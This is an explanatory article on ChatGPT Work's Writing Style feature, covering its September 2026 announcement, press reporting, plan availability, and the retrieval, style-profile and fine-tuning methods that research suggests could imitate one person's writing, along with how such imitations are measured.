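# ChatGPT Work's Writing Style feature: how it imitates a user's writing

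## What did OpenAI add to ChatGPT Work in September 2026?

On 7 September 2026, OpenAI announced Writing Style, a feature that lets ChatGPT learn how a particular user writes. The user gives ChatGPT access to services that hold their past emails, messages and documents, and ChatGPT then drafts new text in their voice.

Writing Style is a feature of ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT that carries out multi-step office tasks using a user's files and services. OpenAI announced it in a post on X and has published little about it since, so working out exactly what it covers requires combining that post with press reports and OpenAI's general documentation for Work.

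### ChatGPT Work and connected apps

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work on 9 July 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe it as an agent, meaning software that takes a series of steps towards a goal without an instruction for each one. Work can research a question, read from a user's apps and files, and produce a finished report, spreadsheet or presentation. The user can follow its progress, change its direction and approve important actions before it takes them. Revell reported in *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Work to automate workplace tasks as AI race intensifies* (2026) that at launch it ran on the model GPT-5.6 and had plugins for Slack (a workplace chat service), Microsoft Teams, Google Drive and SharePoint (Microsoft's store for company documents).

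Work is offered alongside Chat, the older question-and-answer part of ChatGPT. OpenAI's getting-started guide explains when to use each with the example of a team dinner. Work can find the restaurant's email in Gmail, get the headcount and dietary restrictions from Slack, and draft the reply. Since late August, Plus and Pro subscribers can also set up a standing task that starts when a Gmail or Slack message arrives, such as drafting next steps after a client sends feedback. No one is there to ask for a different tone when such a task starts, so any style guidance has to be set beforehand. This is probably part of the reason OpenAI put Writing Style in Work.

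A connected app is an outside service, such as Gmail or Slack, that a user has authorised ChatGPT to read or act in. According to *Connect Microsoft 365 Apps (Outlook, Teams, SharePoint) to ChatGPT*, a guide for staff and students at Chico State, a Californian university, the user opens ChatGPT's settings, picks the app, clicks "Connect", signs in to the outside service if prompted and approves the access. The approval uses OAuth, a common standard for giving one service limited access to another without sharing a password. ChatGPT can then reach only the data that the user can already see. OpenAI replaced its App Directory with a Plugin Directory on the day Work launched, so its newer documents often use "plugin" where the older ones have "app". A plugin can bundle one or more apps with instructions for using them.

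In a company account, the user's consent may not be enough to connect an app. OpenAI's help page on connected apps describes four separate controls: plugin availability, app access, role permissions and authorisation of the outside account. An administrator can disable an app for everyone. An Enterprise customer can also stop people from linking accounts on the company's email domain to a personal ChatGPT workspace, so an employee could not get round a ban at work by connecting the office mailbox at home.

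### What users could already do about style

Before September, ChatGPT had two personalisation settings, and both could affect how it writes. Custom instructions are standing directions that a user writes to shape its answers. OpenAI applies changes to them immediately in all chats, including existing ones. In July 2026, it raised their maximum length from 1,500 to 5,000 characters for Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education users, enough for several hundred words on tone and format.

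The Memory setting lets ChatGPT keep details about a user and reuse them across conversations. OpenAI recommends it for recurring details, such as a person's role, common projects and preferences. Users can ask ChatGPT what it remembers and tell it to remember or forget specific things. Below some answers, ChatGPT lists the sources that shaped them. OpenAI's Memory help page gives past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected email as examples. Email was therefore already used for personalisation in some form, but OpenAI's Memory documentation does not explain how that relates to Writing Style.

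OpenAI's *Customizing ChatGPT* (2025), a guide for people using it at work, had already recommended custom instructions, Memory, careful prompting, projects and custom GPTs (versions of the chatbot that a user sets up for one purpose) as ways to "make ChatGPT sound like you". All of these depend on the user to supply a description or examples. Someone who always closes with "Cheers", for instance, has to notice the habit and write it down, or paste in a few old emails. With Writing Style, ChatGPT takes writing samples from the connected apps itself. On 11 September, four days after the announcement, OpenAI said that it planned to retire custom GPTs and move their users to plugins.

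### From a screenshot to an announcement

The first public sign of the feature came on 4 September, when a user, Gael Breton, posted a picture on X of an unfamiliar ChatGPT setting and asked whether it was new. Stuff, a South African technology site, reproduced the post and the text of the setup screen, where OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT will "write in your voice by referencing examples from your connected apps."

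BleepingComputer, a security news site, covered the story on 7 September. OffSeq's *ChatGPT can now connect to your personal apps to mimic writing style* (2026), an automated summary of that report timestamped 10:36 UTC, says only that OpenAI "appears to be testing" the feature. It lists the feature's sources as Slack, Google Drive, Notion (a notes and shared-documents app) and Gmail. *ChatGPT will be able to mimic the user's style through connected applications*, from the Ukrainian site dev.ua, relayed the same report and added that a limited number of testers had access.

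OpenAI's ChatGPT account announced Writing Style on X the same day. The post probably came after BleepingComputer's report, which was published at 10:36 UTC, the middle of the night at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. The post named Gmail, Google Drive, Slack and SharePoint, and said ChatGPT Work picks up habits from them such as a person's favoured phrases, sign-offs and use of capital letters.

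These are all small habits that a colleague might spot at a glance. The examples do not show whether ChatGPT also learns how someone builds an argument or breaks bad news, or whether it separates how the same person writes to a teammate and to a client. TIC's en la Web's *ChatGPT quiere leer tu Gmail para copiar cómo escribes* (2026), a post on a Spanish web-design blog, says ChatGPT will distinguish how a user writes in Slack from how they write in Gmail, but gives no source. OpenAI did not explain the technique behind the feature.

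Users begin setup by choosing sources. The screen Breton found prompts them to connect three kinds, which dev.ua lists as messaging, documents and email. The Spanish blog places the switch under Personalization in ChatGPT's settings, alongside custom instructions and Memory. That would be the natural place for it, but the blog's writer does not claim to have used the feature.

### Why some outlets still called it a test

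Much of the press continued to describe the feature as a trial after OpenAI had announced it. Webrazzi's *ChatGPT, kullanıcıların yazım tarzını öğrenmek için Gmail, Slack ve Notion'dan yararlanacak* (2026) did so in Turkish on the morning of 8 September, and Ogouchi's *ChatGPT peut désormais imiter votre style d’écriture* (2026) did so in France an hour later. Guerrero's *ChatGPT presenta función para adaptar tu estilo de escritura* (2026) followed in Mexico on 9 September. On 10 September, TIC's en la Web described a closed test with no release date, and on 11 September the Syrian state news agency, SANA, was still reporting a test in *OpenAI teste une nouvelle fonctionnalité d’imiter le style d’écriture des utilisateurs* (2026).

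The five reports, in three languages, are weaker evidence against a release than they look, because most of them seem to go back to one BleepingComputer article from before the announcement. The full headline of Ogouchi's piece is a close French translation of BleepingComputer's, and TIC's en la Web links to BleepingComputer. Notion, which BleepingComputer had named and OpenAI's post had not, is in the headline or summary of the Turkish, French and Mexican reports and in the opening of the Spanish one. SharePoint, which OpenAI did name, is in none of those places. Four writers working from OpenAI's post would be unlikely to all name Notion instead of SharePoint.

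The Spanish blog also reports, without a quotation or link, that Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI had confirmed the feature's existence. This adds little, because OpenAI's own account had confirmed it three days before. More likely, a limited test was under way by 4 September and OpenAI made the feature public on the 7th. The setting may still have taken days to reach every eligible user, since OpenAI often releases in stages, as it did with Work. A user who looked for Writing Style on 9 September and didn't find it would have had good reason to believe the older story.

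### Which apps count

The early reports list the same apps as OpenAI, except that they have Notion instead of SharePoint. SharePoint had been among the plugins for Work since the July launch. OpenAI's help collection includes a guide to connecting Notion, so Notion's absence from the announcement does not mean that ChatGPT cannot read it.

A likely explanation is that each list gave only examples. Both cover the same three categories from the setup screen: messaging (Slack), email (Gmail) and documents (Google Drive, Notion or SharePoint). Stuff mentions Dropbox as another possible source of documents, which fits. Or OpenAI may have changed the supported apps between the test and the release. It has not published a complete list that would settle this.

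On 10 September, OpenAI added SharePoint, along with Box and Dropbox, to ChatGPT's Library, where users browse their stored files and pull them into a conversation. The update is for finding and opening documents. Nothing in the release notes entry is about learning anyone's style, although the SharePoint addition could be mistaken for part of Writing Style.

### Plans and devices

A news aggregator's account of the announcement gave the availability as all paid plans. OpenAI's documents support most of that claim, with a doubt over Go, the cheapest subscription. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Work, an AI tool capable of handling workloads*, reported in July that desktop, mobile and web users all had access to Work. The company's release notes are more exact, and the answer depends on the device:

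| Plan | Work on web and mobile, July 2026 | Work in the desktop app, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Free | No | Yes |
| Go | No | Yes |
| Plus, Business | Yes, some days after launch | Yes |
| Pro | Yes, from launch | Yes |
| Enterprise, Edu | Yes, but off by default during a two-week preview | Yes |

The desktop column is based on a 16 July update, in which OpenAI put the choice between Chat and Work into its macOS and Windows app and said the change was live for all plans. If Writing Style is available wherever Work is, a Go subscriber might have it on a laptop but not on a phone. Later entries don't resolve this. The entry on SharePoint and the Library has two lists of eligible plans for use in Chat and Work on the web, and only one includes Go. When OpenAI brought a new model to Work in late October, it listed Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu, but not Go.

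Writing Style is probably available on those five plans, unless an administrator has turned it off. Its availability on Go is uncertain. Free users can open Work on the desktop, but the aggregator's wording excludes them from Writing Style. On every plan, Work does not run inside a project (a folder of related chats and files) whose owner has limited its memory to that project, so Writing Style would be unavailable there too.

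### The record since September

OpenAI's consumer release notes contain no entry for Writing Style between the announcement and 30 October. The omission is odd because the notes include details as small as a game of Snake that some users will see while they wait for an image (8 September). The separate notes for Enterprise and Edu customers, as they stood on 27 October, also appear to have no September entry for the feature, and OpenAI does not seem to have published a help page about it. The missing entries don't show that OpenAI withdrew the feature, since the notes do not record a withdrawal either. But OpenAI's only description of Writing Style is still its short post on X, which leaves out most of what an administrator or a cautious user would want to know.

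OpenAI brought GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to ChatGPT Work on 22 September and began adding GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. GPT-6.1 Terra followed on 26 October, and OpenAI (2026) lists writing among the tasks it supports. A Writing Style imitation that someone judged in the first week of September may therefore have come from a different model than the one a user would get by November.

ChatGPT can also access more of what people write. In August OpenAI let users on some paid plans connect several Gmail accounts at once, so that they could use personal and work mail in the same conversation. In September it extended support for multiple accounts to other plugins and to all plans, and on 27 October it added a plugin for Apple's iCloud Mail. OpenAI has also added new places to write, including a ChatGPT sidebar in Microsoft Word and shared documents called Pages. OpenAI does not mention Writing Style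 in its notes on these additions, so it is unclear from them whether a user who has set it up for email would get the same voice in Word, or whether ChatGPT would blend samples from personal and work mailboxes into one voice.

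## How can a language model learn one person's style?

A language model writes by predicting one small piece of text after another, based on everything in its input. If the input contains nothing about the user, the model writes in the style its developers trained into it, which is partly why so many AI-drafted emails sound alike. To make it write like a particular person, a developer can add some of that person's past writing, or a description of their writing habits, to the input. The developer can also train the model further on the person's writing, which changes its weights, the internal numbers that determine its predictions.

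OpenAI has not disclosed which of these methods Writing Style uses, or whether it combines them. In *ChatGPT научится писать как вы. И для этого прочитает вашу переписку*, published on the Russian security site SecurityLab on 8 September, Antipov (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many examples the feature analyses or whether it keeps a separate profile of the user's style. Antipov still described the feature as a limited test at that time. OpenAI does not appear to have answered either question since.

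### An illustration with invented messages

Marta is an invented user who runs a small company that builds museum displays. Suppose ChatGPT can read three emails that she sent to clients:

- "Hi Tom, Quick one: the panels are at the printer and should reach you on Thursday. I'd hold off booking the fitters until I've seen them. Thanks, M"
- "Hi Ruth, Sorry, the lighting quote came in £400 over what I told you. I've asked for a cheaper fitting and will know by Monday. Thanks, M"
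- "Hi Dan, Quick one: could you send the floor plan again? The one I have is from before they moved the door. Thanks, M"

It can also read three Slack messages to her colleagues:

- "panels here. two scratched :("
- "can someone ring the printer, i'm on site til 3"
- "yep go ahead"

A style profile is a written description of a person's habits of writing, drawn from samples like these. Marta's might look like this:

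| Habit | Emails to clients | Slack messages to colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | "Hi" and a first name | None |
| Small updates and requests | Often start with "Quick one:" | Go straight to the point |
| Bad news | "Sorry", then the problem, then what she is doing about it | The bare fact and a sad face |
| Capitals | Standard | Almost none |
| Sign-off | "Thanks, M" | None |
| Avoids | Pleasantries, long apologies | Formal wording |

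Marta now asks ChatGPT to tell Ruth that two panels arrived scratched, that the printer is replacing them, and that the installation will move from Monday to Wednesday. A model that knew nothing about her might write:

> Dear Ruth, I hope you're well. I'm writing to let you know about a slight delay to your installation. Unfortunately, two of the panels arrived with scratches, and our printer is now preparing replacements. As a result, we will need to move the installation from Monday to Wednesday. I sincerely apologise for any inconvenience and appreciate your understanding. Kind regards, Marta

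With the profile or the old emails in its input, it might write:

> Hi Ruth, Sorry, two of the panels arrived scratched, so we'll be installing on Wednesday instead of Monday. The printer is replacing them. Thanks, M

Both drafts contain the same facts, but the styled one is less than half as long. The greeting and sign-off were easy to copy. Marta's habit of putting bad news in her first sentence is harder to learn, because only one of the six samples shows it. A cruder profile would list "Quick one:" as her normal opening because two of her three emails start that way. Ruth would then get an email that began "Quick one: your installation is late", which Marta would never send, even though it uses her favourite phrase.

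### Placing writing samples in the input

The simplest way to show a model someone's style is to paste a few of their texts into the prompt. But a mailbox may hold tens of thousands of messages, so an automatic system has to choose which ones to include. It can do this through retrieval, which means searching a collection for the texts most useful to the task and adding them to the model's input.

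Patel, Kini and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation*, a November paper by researchers at the University of Chicago, Adobe Research and elsewhere, used a standard version of retrieval as their baseline. It works as follows:

1. A separate, smaller model converts each of the person's past texts into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts on similar subjects get similar vectors.
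2. The same model converts the new request into a vector.
3. The system scores each past text *d* against the request *x* by the dot product, E(*x*) · E(*d*): it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results.
4. The four texts with the highest scores go into the prompt, together with the task and a short instruction such as "Following the given patterns".

The model's weights don't change, so once it finishes the draft, the samples no longer affect the model unless the system retrieves them again.

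This kind of search ranks texts mainly by subject. Marta's request mentions panels and a printer, so her email to Tom about panels at the printer would probably come first. Her email to Ruth about the lighting quote is the only one that shows how she breaks bad news, but it has less in common with the request and could rank lower. The ranking doesn't matter with three emails, because they all fit in the prompt, but if she had thirty thousand, the search might leave out the useful one.

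A retrieval system has to either store an index of the vectors or search the connected app again for each request. OpenAI's *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT* describes a similar search feature that ChatGPT already has for business and education accounts, which looks across Slack, SharePoint, Google Drive and GitHub to answer a question. Finding examples of the user's own writing would need a different query and a filter for authorship, but could use much of the same infrastructure.

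The model has to read the retrieved texts with every request. Four emails of 150 words add 600 words, which is little for a current model. A system can show the user which texts it retrieved, much as ChatGPT already lists the sources behind some of its answers. But it can't easily show which habits the model took from them, so a user who dislikes a draft may see that it drew on four good emails and still not know what went wrong.

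A model may also copy content from the writing samples along with their style. For example, after reading about a lighting quote that was £400 over budget, it may mention the £400 in an email about scratched panels. Patel and colleagues warn that text generated from a user's documents can repeat whole sentences from them and invent figures, and they advise anyone deploying such a system to check for both.

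### Extracting a style profile

Retrieval leaves the model to decide for itself what is distinctive about the samples. Patel and colleagues wanted it to write its conclusions down first, so they drew up StylePrism, a list of 28 aspects of writing style in seven categories:

| Category | Aspects |
|---|---|
| Lexical choice | Favourite words; use or avoidance of common openers such as "The"; specialist vocabulary; intensifiers; hedging |
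| Syntactic patterns | Sentence length and complexity; active or passive voice; joining clauses with "and" or nesting them with "because"; punctuation; enumerations |
| Discourse markers | Transitional phrases; ways of opening; ways of closing; frequency of citations |
| Structural organisation | Paragraph structure; sequence of steps such as problem, method and result; framing of arguments; names of sections |
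| Pragmatic tone | Formality; politeness; ways of addressing the reader; figurative language; certainty |
| Formatting and layout | Bullets and headings; density of paragraphs; emphasis and capitals |
| Cross-task variability | Changes of style between kinds of writing; habits that persist whatever the subject |

The three habits OpenAI mentioned in its announcement (favoured phrases, sign-offs and capital letters) correspond to three of these 28.

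The researchers' writing method, SP-Refine, uses the list in four steps, each of which is one request to the model:

1. **Extract.** The model reads four retrieved samples and fills in every aspect with a pattern and quoted evidence. For 22 of the aspects it also records what the writer avoids. Where the samples show nothing, it must say so rather than guess.
2. **Draft.** In a separate request, the model sees the samples and the task but not the profile. The prompt tells it to work out the author's style silently, write a draft, check it against the samples and return only the text.
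3. **Revise and score.** The model rewrites the draft to fit the profile and the samples without changing any facts. It then scores its own revision from 1 to 5 on vocabulary, syntax, tone, structure and formatting, and names the weakest points.
4. **Revise again.** It fixes whatever scored 1 or 2, then improves whatever scored 3, and leaves the rest alone.

A profile is only a few pages of text, which a service could save once and reuse for months or rebuild for each task, as the researchers did. Building one takes a single request, and the model then has to read it for every later draft. Its great advantage is that the user can read it too. Marta could see "opens with 'Quick one:'" in her profile and correct it.

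Patel and colleagues print one complete profile, which the model Grok-4.1-Fast wrote from four abstracts by a computer-networking researcher. Much of it is accurate. It predicted that the researcher's next abstract would move from problem to method to evaluation to results, in sentences averaging 24 words. The real abstract follows that order, and its sentences average 25.5 words. The profile also identified the phrase "is carried out using", which appears again word for word. In another case, a profile of an album reviewer correctly predicted the odd bracketed sign-off that ends each of the reviewer's pieces.

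But the networking researcher's profile contains errors. It quotes two sentences as examples of long ones, but they are 13 and 21 words long, and it miscounts them as 12 and 19. Under formatting, it lists the dashes and the heading "SAMPLE 1" that the study's prompt had put between the texts. Two of the four abstracts were nearly identical, and the profile presents their similarity as proof of a stable style, although a near-copy gives the model almost no new information.

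A correct profile can still mislead, because people sometimes depart from their habits. The four abstracts were almost entirely impersonal, so the profile included advice against using the first person, but the researcher wrote "we propose" and "we derive" in the next abstract. The reviewer left out a star rating, which the profile had listed as a distinctive habit.

### What the profile added to the samples

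To test whether all this helps, Patel and colleagues had three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Grok-4.1-Fast and GPT-5.4-nano) write research abstracts, Amazon reviews and Reddit posts on behalf of people whose real text the researchers already had. Across 8,834 test cases, they used three standard measures, ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L and METEOR, to score how much wording each output shared with the real text. This gave 27 comparisons, one for each combination of model, task and measure.

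SP-Refine beat the retrieval baseline in 25 of the 27, by 10.2% on average. Both exceptions involved Grok. The gain was largest for GPT-5.4-nano's reviews, where METEOR rose from 0.189 to 0.256. When the researchers removed the samples and had the model write from the profile alone, it did worse than SP-Refine in all 27. They concluded that a profile works as a guide for revision but cannot replace the samples.

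That is a fair reading of the word counts, but shared words are a poor measure of style. Two emails can have the same voice and hardly a noun in common. The researchers therefore also had GPT-5.4-nano compare each output with the real text and score its style from 1 to 5. Averaged over the three models, their scores come out like this:

| What the model had | Abstracts | Reviews | Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|---|
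| The task only | 2.96 | 1.98 | 1.80 |
| Four random samples by the same person | 3.09 | 2.11 | 1.84 |
| Four retrieved samples, brief instruction (the baseline) | 3.21 | 2.22 | 1.94 |
| Four retrieved samples, instruction to infer the style and check the draft | 3.39 | 2.30 | 2.22 |
| The profile only | 3.39 | 2.48 | 2.12 |
| Samples, profile and two revisions (SP-Refine) | 3.43 | 2.40 | 2.20 |

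On these scores, the profile alone does about as well as the samples, and on reviews it scores highest. Much of this is due to formatting, because a model can easily follow a written rule such as "no headings", but when it reads samples it may copy the labels around them. On vocabulary, the profile scored below the samples for every model and task. A profile can record that Marta is brief, but her emails contain many more of the words she uses.

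The differences between the methods in the table are small compared with how far they all fall short of a perfect score. None reached 2.5 out of 5 on reviews or Reddit posts. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because the judge compared each output with what the person actually wrote, so a draft that sounded right but made different points would have lost marks. The judge was also one of the three language models being tested. Other studies have directly measured how often human readers can tell an imitation from the person's own writing.

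The method in the fourth row may be the most useful for building a product. It uses a single request, with the same four samples as the baseline but a better instruction. On abstracts and Reddit posts, this improved on the baseline more than choosing relevant samples instead of random ones did. SP-Refine needs four requests and scored higher on style than this method in only five of the nine combinations of model and task, so a company with hundreds of millions of users might hesitate to pay for the three extra requests.

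More rounds of polishing would probably not help either. Patel and colleagues used a judge that had access to the real text to pick the best of SP-Refine's three successive drafts, and the overlap barely changed. DeepSeek and Grok improved greatly only when they were given the person's real text while revising. The drafts lacked information about what the person wanted to say that day. Unlike the people in this test, an office user can supply some of that information in the request.

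### Fine-tuning on one person's texts

Fine-tuning changes a model's internal weights by training it further, in this case on one user's texts. A developer would pair each of Marta's old emails with an instruction that could have produced it, such as "tell Ruth the lighting quote is £400 over". For each pair, training adjusts the weights slightly to make Marta's actual words more probable after that instruction. It usually goes through all her emails several times. Afterwards the model writes like her without any samples in its input.

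Changing every weight in a large model for every user would be very expensive, so developers tend to use a shortcut such as low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The weights are arranged in large grids. A grid W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds a correction, so the model computes with W + BA, where B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Training changes only B and A, which together hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W. The provider stores one small set of corrections per user and loads it when that user asks for a draft.

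Even so, each user needs a training run, and another whenever their writing changes significantly. The corrections also work only with the model they were trained on. The user can inspect almost nothing, because the corrections are stored as numbers rather than readable statements such as "signs off with M". The method also needs plenty of text. A model trained on six messages would be likely to memorise them, including the £400 figure. If Marta later deleted one of her emails, the provider would normally have to retrain without it to be sure of removing its influence.

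Patel and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether it would imitate a writer better than samples or a profile. With a large and consistent archive, it might well produce the closest imitation, since the model could learn from thousands of texts instead of four.

### Which method fits OpenAI's wording

According to OpenAI's setup screen, ChatGPT will write in the user's voice by "referencing examples" from connected apps. This comes close to describing retrieval. The announcement on X lists habits that ChatGPT picks up, which sounds more like a profile, although a model that only read a few samples would pick up the same habits. OpenAI doesn't mention training a model for each user in either text.

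Fine-tuning is also unlikely because OpenAI would have had to train each new model separately for every Writing Style user, and it added four new models to ChatGPT Work between 22 September and 26 October. Saved samples and profiles are ordinary text, so any model can use them.

OpenAI's general rules are also weak evidence against the idea that the feature trains a private set of weights for each user. According to Antipov, OpenAI states that it does not train its general-purpose models on information taken directly from Gmail, Calendar or Drive, apart from exceptions such as feedback that a user chooses to send. Private weights for one user would not strictly break that rule. The rule is also relevant to a different suspicion, raised by Stuff, that OpenAI would be even happier if the feature also collected people's styles as training data.

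ChatGPT can already produce something like a profile on request. OpenAI's *Plugin use cases and prompts* suggests that users ask it to describe their email style in Gmail and recommend improvements. The result could be stored as a Skill, which OpenAI's *Plugins and skills* introduces as a way to save how a user wants something done. OpenAI could therefore have built Writing Style almost entirely from existing features, though neither document shows how it works.

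ChatGPT most likely retrieves samples of the user's writing, perhaps with a short profile saved alongside them. A user could look for clues by disconnecting Gmail and asking for another email. If the imitation immediately got much worse, ChatGPT was probably fetching samples each time. If it stayed just as good, ChatGPT had saved either a profile or copies of the samples. OpenAI also has not explained how long it would keep a saved profile.

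### What can go wrong in choosing samples

All three methods need text that the user actually wrote, in the right setting. Patel and colleagues used unusually clean test data, much cleaner than the text in an office worker's accounts. Each sample was a complete review, post or abstract from one user's history, and all four samples were the same kind of text as the one to be written.

**Documents with several authors.** Three colleagues may have written the proposal in a user's SharePoint folder, and the user may have done no more than upload it. The owner's name on a file is poor evidence of who wrote the sentences. Version history can sometimes show who typed which passage, but a paragraph that someone pasted in will appear under the name of the person who pasted it. (Research abstracts have this problem too, and it may be one reason the networking researcher's style seemed to shift between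 "we" and the passive.)

**Quoted replies.** An email reply usually has the earlier messages underneath it. In a long thread, a message Marta sent may contain twenty of her own words and four hundred of Tom's, including his usual opening, "I trust this finds you well". A system has to remove quoted text, legal disclaimers and automatic signatures before it learns from the message. The profile that took "SAMPLE 1" for a formatting habit shows that a model can mistake such text for style. Slack is easier because each message has a single named sender.

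ChatGPT users can now connect both personal and work accounts. Someone who writes jokey emails to a sister and careful ones to a regulator could get a voice somewhere between the two that suits neither. ChatGPT can also reach more personal writing than before. In August, OpenAI released a Mac plugin that can read and search a user's text messages, although the company has not named them as a source for Writing Style.

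People write in different registers, which are the varieties of language they use for particular settings, such as chat with colleagues or letters to clients. A system that averaged Marta's samples might send Ruth "hi ruth, two panels scratched :( install weds now. Thanks, M". Each feature of that message comes from Marta's own writing, but the combination is wrong for an email to Ruth. The obvious remedy is to choose samples by app and recipient as well as by subject, so that an email to Ruth draws on earlier emails to Ruth. StylePrism includes an aspect for how style changes between tasks, but the model had only four samples of the same kind, so it had no changes to find. The networking researcher's profile describes the style as "highly consistent across topics".

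ChatGPT could end up imitating its own writing. OpenAI says its plugins can draft Gmail replies and Slack messages, and once a user sends a drafted email, it looks the same in the sent folder as one the user wrote. If ChatGPT wrote 30% of a user's sent mail and the system picked four samples at random, the chance that at least one was ChatGPT's would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Any small error in the imitation could then be copied into the next one, and over a year or two the user's recorded style might drift towards the model's default. Drafts that the user rewrote heavily would do less harm. OpenAI could prevent most of this by marking the texts ChatGPT produced and leaving them out, but it has not said whether it does.

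Old or repetitive texts cause milder problems. A job application from 2014 may no longer sound like its author, and fifty copies of the same invoice reminder can outweigh everything else in a mailbox.

OpenAI has not described any way to exclude particular texts, but users can choose which sources to connect. Someone who writes their own emails but shares every document with a team would probably do better to connect Gmail and leave SharePoint out.

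### Earlier ChatGPT options and rival tools

Before Writing Style, ChatGPT users could apply two of these methods by hand. In its 2025 guide, OpenAI suggested pasting in examples and asking ChatGPT to mirror them in a new draft, which puts samples in the input without retrieval. It also suggested asking for a summary of one's tone, word choice and sentence length. That summary is a simple style profile that a user could save in custom instructions. The guide uses the phrase "training ChatGPT with style samples" for marketing copy, but its instructions involve pasting text into a chat, which doesn't change the model's weights.

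Memory can hold a looser profile, made up of preferences that ChatGPT has noted over time. TechRadar's *ChatGPT can write like you* recommends asking ChatGPT why it chose a particular wording. The answer may be useful, but a model's explanation of its own draft is a plausible reconstruction, so the saved notes are better evidence of what information it had available.

In March 2026 OpenAI seemed to be working on something in between. Android Authority's *Writing with ChatGPT may soon start sounding more like you* (2026) described screenshots of a dialogue box labelled "Create a template (Beta)", where users could upload examples for ChatGPT to match in tone, structure and voice. The screenshots showed unfinished software, so they don't establish that the feature was ever released. The user would have picked every sample, which takes some work but avoids most of the faults above. For example,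 a person choosing five emails to represent their style is unlikely to include one that a colleague wrote.

Anthropic's Claude takes the same approach. Antipov reports that Claude's Styles feature lets users create a custom style by uploading files or pasting in samples, and considers OpenAI's design potentially more convenient because users don't have to prepare the examples. Convenience is the main difference, since a model given the same five emails has the same material whether a user uploaded them or a search found them.

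Google and Microsoft have an advantage over both companies because they run the mailboxes. In September 2023 Microsoft announced an option called "Sound like me" for Copilot in Outlook, promising drafts that would match the user's style and voice. That description is too general to show which method it used. In May 2025 Google announced personalised smart replies for Gmail, which would look through a user's past emails and Drive files and match the user's usual tone and greetings. That description fits retrieval. Google and Microsoft both announced automatic imitation of a user's email more than a year before Writing Style appeared, though their products may work differently now. ChatGPT Work's version is broader mainly in its sources, since it can draw on Gmail, Slack and SharePoint together, which belong to three different companies.

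## How closely do the imitations match the real writer?

Greetings and sign-offs are a small part of how someone writes, so a draft can open with "Hi Ruth", close with "Thanks, M" and still not read like an email from Marta. Much of the rest is habit that the writer has never noticed and couldn't list, such as how often they leave out "that" or how long their sentences are. Researchers have to measure these habits to judge an imitation, and they haven't agreed on how to do it.

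On most of the measures used, a model given a few samples of a person's writing imitates that person's writing more closely than a model given none. It does better with emails than with blogs or forum posts. Software can still usually distinguish the imitation from the person's own writing. There is much less evidence on whether friends and colleagues can tell the difference.

### Ways of measuring an imitation

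Word-overlap scores such as METEOR, which Patel and colleagues used, take little computation and are repeatable, but they miss similarities in style when the wording differs. They also give copied text a high score. For that reason, *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026) treats high overlap with an author's old texts, measured by a similar score called BLEU, as a warning sign that the model may be reproducing them.

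Authorship verification estimates whether the same person wrote two texts. Forensic linguists use it on disputed messages. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and then emailed her family and friends as her for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too, but linguists working on the case saw that his had a different grammatical function from hers. Some verification methods count small grammatical words or short runs of characters, while others use neural networks. Their usual weakness is that a shared subject can make texts by different people look like one person's work, as with two emails about the same printer.

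Style-similarity models turn each text into a list of numbers, and developers train them to produce similar lists for texts by the same author, whatever the subject. Several of the 2026 studies use a model called LUAR, which was trained on Reddit posts. Its score for two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction. The score doesn't show why two texts are similar or different. It also varies with the length and kind of text, so a 0.65 in one study may reflect a better imitation than a 0.70 in another.

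AI-text detectors such as GPTZero and Pangram estimate whether a machine wrote a text, but they don't compare it with Marta's writing. A draft that sounded exactly like Tom would pass, and one that sounded like Marta except for a few machine-like phrases might fail.

Human judges can respond to the whole text, but strangers have only a few samples to go on, and friends may recognise a fact rather than the style. Writers may not be reliable judges of their own voice either. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people edited AI drafts of personal texts, such as apologies and wedding vows, until they sounded right. The participants felt that the edited texts represented them as well as their unaided writing did, but LUAR scored those texts as closer to AI writing than to the participants' own. *Beating the Style Detector* (Maier, Zaiss and Bayer, 2026)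 reran the analysis and confirmed a correlation of only 0.24 between the writers' ratings and LUAR's scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

### Which measures work

*Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested the measures of style similarity on 636 cases from eight kinds of writing, including emails, blogs, news and song lyrics. Each case tested whether a measure could identify which of two texts was closer in style to a reference text. In the easiest of three versions, the wrong answer was by a different author and in a different kind of writing. In a harder version, it was by a different author but in the same kind of writing. In the hardest, a language model wrote both texts in response to the same request, but was given a sample of the author's writing for only one of them.

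| Measure | Other author, other kind of writing | Other author, same kind of writing | AI drafts with and without a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| METEOR | 78.3% | 65.4% | 54.7% |
| BLEU | 86.9% | 70.0% | 63.1% |
| StyleDistance, a style-similarity model | 92.6% | 66.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 96.1% | 80.7% | 67.8% |
| Best combination of measures | 96.7% | 80.2% | 69.3% |

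The last column is the most relevant to Writing Style, and every measure does badly in it. GPT-4.1's small lead over BLEU there could be due to chance. A simple vote among five measures that don't use a language model did as well as GPT-4.1 (68.2%), so Jangra and colleagues recommend combining measures. The smallest language models they tried as judges did no better than guessing, and some did worse. Emails and Reddit posts were the hardest material. Even the best combination was barely above chance at spotting the personalised draft in these. The researchers attribute this to the short texts and, for the emails, to a corporate style that the writers shared.

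Flaws in the measures don't fully explain these low scores. The test treats the draft written with the sample as the correct answer even if the sample made no difference to the model's writing, in which case there was nothing to detect. Human annotators also agreed less often on style (64% of the time) than on content (78%).

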